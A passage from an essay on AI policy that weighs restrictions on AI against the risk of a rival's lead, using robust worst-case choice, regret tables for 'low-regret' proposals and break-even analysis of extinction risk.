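The adversary's reply to a policy also doesn't give a belief that would support that policy. Against restrictions, the adversary raises the chance of a disaster caused by a rival to 34%, and nobody who believed that figure would restrict AI. If the government can instead restrict AI partially, and each loss changes in proportion, the robust policy is to go 57% of the way to full restrictions. The worst-case model for that policy puts the chance of a disaster from unrestricted AI at 10% and the chance of one from a rival at 8%. Someone who believed both numbers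 would have no reason to prefer any other policy, so critics should examine these numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise works, because a measure that reduces the risks from superintelligence may worsen those from ordinary AI, and vice versa. If partial restrictions barely reduced either disaster, there might be no single worst-case model to display, as there was none when flood walls came in only one size. The government could still show the two replies side by side.

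Some proposals, such as *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, try to avoid the choice. Readers can check the "low-regret" label, because a low-regret policy should have small regret in every future on the list, including those in which AI is safe and those in which a rival gets ahead. A table estimating the regret of each of the 23 policies in half a dozen futures would be enough to begin with, even if the estimates were rough.

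Sunstein's break-even analysis requires even less. It calculates how much a restriction would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Under Jones's assumptions, the loss from extinction in ten years is worth about 122 years of output today, counting only people now alive. A restriction that costs 5% of output for ten years costs half a year's output, so it has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. If it costs 20% because the country gives up rapid growth, it has to lower the chance by 1.6 points.

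If we treat the forecasts as estimates for the next decade, we can compare them with the 0.4 points. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would reject the restriction even if it removed the danger entirely. Someone who puts it at 3% would accept the restriction if it removed about a seventh of the risk, and someone who puts it at 25% would accept it if it removed about a sixtieth. All of them would reject it if they thought it mainly helped a reckless rival.
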